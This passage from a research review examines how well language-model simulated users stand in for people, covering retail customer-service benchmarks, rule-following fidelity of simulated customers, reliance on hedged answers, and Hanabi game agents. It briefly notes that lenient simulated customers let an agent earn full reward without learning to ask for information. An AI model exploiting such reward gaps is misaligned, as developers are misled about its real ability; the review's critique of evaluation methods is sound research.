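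Even the fine-tuned simulator has a weakness similar to that of the Hanabi models. It was trained on conversations with older assistants, and as the new assistant changes in training, it produces replies that no user in those conversations saw. Suh and colleagues suggest running shorter simulations that branch off from real conversations, or collecting new human data at intervals. Collecting new data brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

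### Simulated customers and real ones

Other researchers have compared simulated users directly with people, using an agent they did not train further. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used retail tasks from τ-Bench, a test in which a language-model agent has to change orders or handle returns for a customer. A task succeeds if the shop's database ends in the right state and the agent has given the customer the required information.

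With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending on which of four language models played the customer. A developer comparing two agents could mistake a difference of this size for a difference in their quality.

The researchers then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria act as customers. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. They summarized the mismatch as

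error = Σ wᵢ · | human success rateᵢ − simulated success rateᵢ |

where i is the difficulty level and wᵢ its share of the human tasks. For people in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

The simulated success rate averages 50 percent over the six levels by construction, which is close to the Americans' rate of 45.2 percent. But a simulation can be close on average and still be wrong at individual levels. On the tasks where the simulated customer always failed, people succeeded 30.8 percent of the time. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because an agent that succeeds one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some tasks in the lowest group were therefore probably easier than they looked.

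Selection can't explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew on the same tasks. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Success rate | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
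| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success rates did not differ statistically significantly between countries, but across all ages they did between the two American dialects. The gap was largest among people over 55, at 52.1 against 33.4 percent, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. If developers train an agent with simulated customers who write like the more successful group, the agent gets little practice with the people it already serves worst.

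Simulated customers were also more polite, using expressions such as "please" or "thank you" in 39.2 percent of their messages, twice as often as people did. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They traced the failure to the customer in 62 percent of the conversations with people and 40 percent of the simulated ones. People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them. Real customers know what they want without reading instructions, so some of these failures may come from the experiment rather than from normal human behaviour.

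In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) examine how well a simulated customer follows its instructions, such as waiting until the agent asks before giving information. They used 375 tasks from telephone, airline, retail and banking services, with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven language models as customers. For each task, a language model wrote a list of rules for the customer to follow. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the customer broke none of them.

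Changing only the simulated customer moved the agent's average success rate from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. In 24.4 percent of the successful conversations, the customer had broken a rule. The most common fault was giving information too early, which hardly affected success but saved the agent about one tool call per successful conversation. An agent trained with such customers would earn full reward without learning to ask for the information it needs.

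Jain and Sandhu stress that a simulator with a high fidelity score isn't necessarily humanlike. One simulated telephone customer broke the rules by opening with a name and number, but many real callers do that. The people in Seshadri and colleagues' experiment, who often carried out only part of their instructions, might have scored poorly. The score is also uncertain, because the same language model wrote the rules and graded the conversations. The grader found nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 telephone conversations where the customer failed to take a required action. Jain and Sandhu didn't train any agents, so it's still unknown whether simulated customers with higher scores produce better agents.

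### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

A simulated user could also stand in for people when measuring trust in an assistant, if it relied on the assistant in the same circumstances as they do. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) tested this by repeating the published Rel-A.I. experiment with language models in place of people. In the original, 50 people saw only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the openings expressed three degrees of certainty.

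The table shows reliance rates averaged over the five subjects. For the language models, each rate is the average probability of choosing to rely, with the two options shown in both orders.

| Certainty of the opening | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High ("I'm certain it's") | 86.7% | 42.9% | 35.1% | 11.8% |
| Medium ("I think it's") | 54.3% | 33.2% | 22.4% | 7.1% |
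| Low ("I'm not sure it's") | 9.4% | 11.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Like people, all three models relied more on confident answers, but the difference in reliance between high and low certainty was 77 percentage points for people and at most 35 for the models. Mistral Small's reliance rates were the closest to people's overall, but still differed by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 combinations of subject and certainty. An assistant trained with such a simulated user would learn that confident wording matters much less than it does to people.

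The differences between subjects were harder to reproduce. For example, people relied slightly more on answers about mathematics than about law. Mistral Small's error on such differences averaged 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subjects gives an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5. For one other model, adding descriptions of different kinds of people to the instructions cut the error in overall rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised the error on subject differences from 10.3 to 17.2.

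The comparison has weaknesses. The original researchers had not released individual choices or which openings went with which questions, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. They tested only openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters, not the leading commercial ones. They also disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the text. A newer model might match people better, but a developer would have to check it against human choices before relying on it.

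### Which human responses the simulations have matched

The evidence for simulated people is strongest for task outcomes in games. Agents trained with human models scored well with real people in Overcooked and Hanabi. In customer service, simulated users gave roughly the right average success rate for some groups but the wrong one for others. None of these customer service comparisons involved training an agent with the simulated users.

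How closely simulated people match real people's behaviour depends on what researchers measure. The Hanabi models hint about as often as people and often choose the same move. Language models that play users are too polite, rarely leave the conversation and respond too weakly to expressed certainty. Fine-tuning on real messages corrects some of these faults, but no measure of similarity to people has yet proved reliable enough to replace testing the trained assistant.

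The use of simulated people to judge preference has the least support. Suh and colleagues showed that people prefer an assistant trained with a more realistic simulated user. That result tests a surrogate after an agent has maximized it, but it does not show that a simulated person can report what a real partner would feel. Researchers could test this by having simulated players complete four games with each of the eight Hanabi agents from 2025 and answer the same teamwork questions, then comparing their answers with the 482 human ratings. Agents trained to raise the simulated ratings would then need to be tested with new human players.
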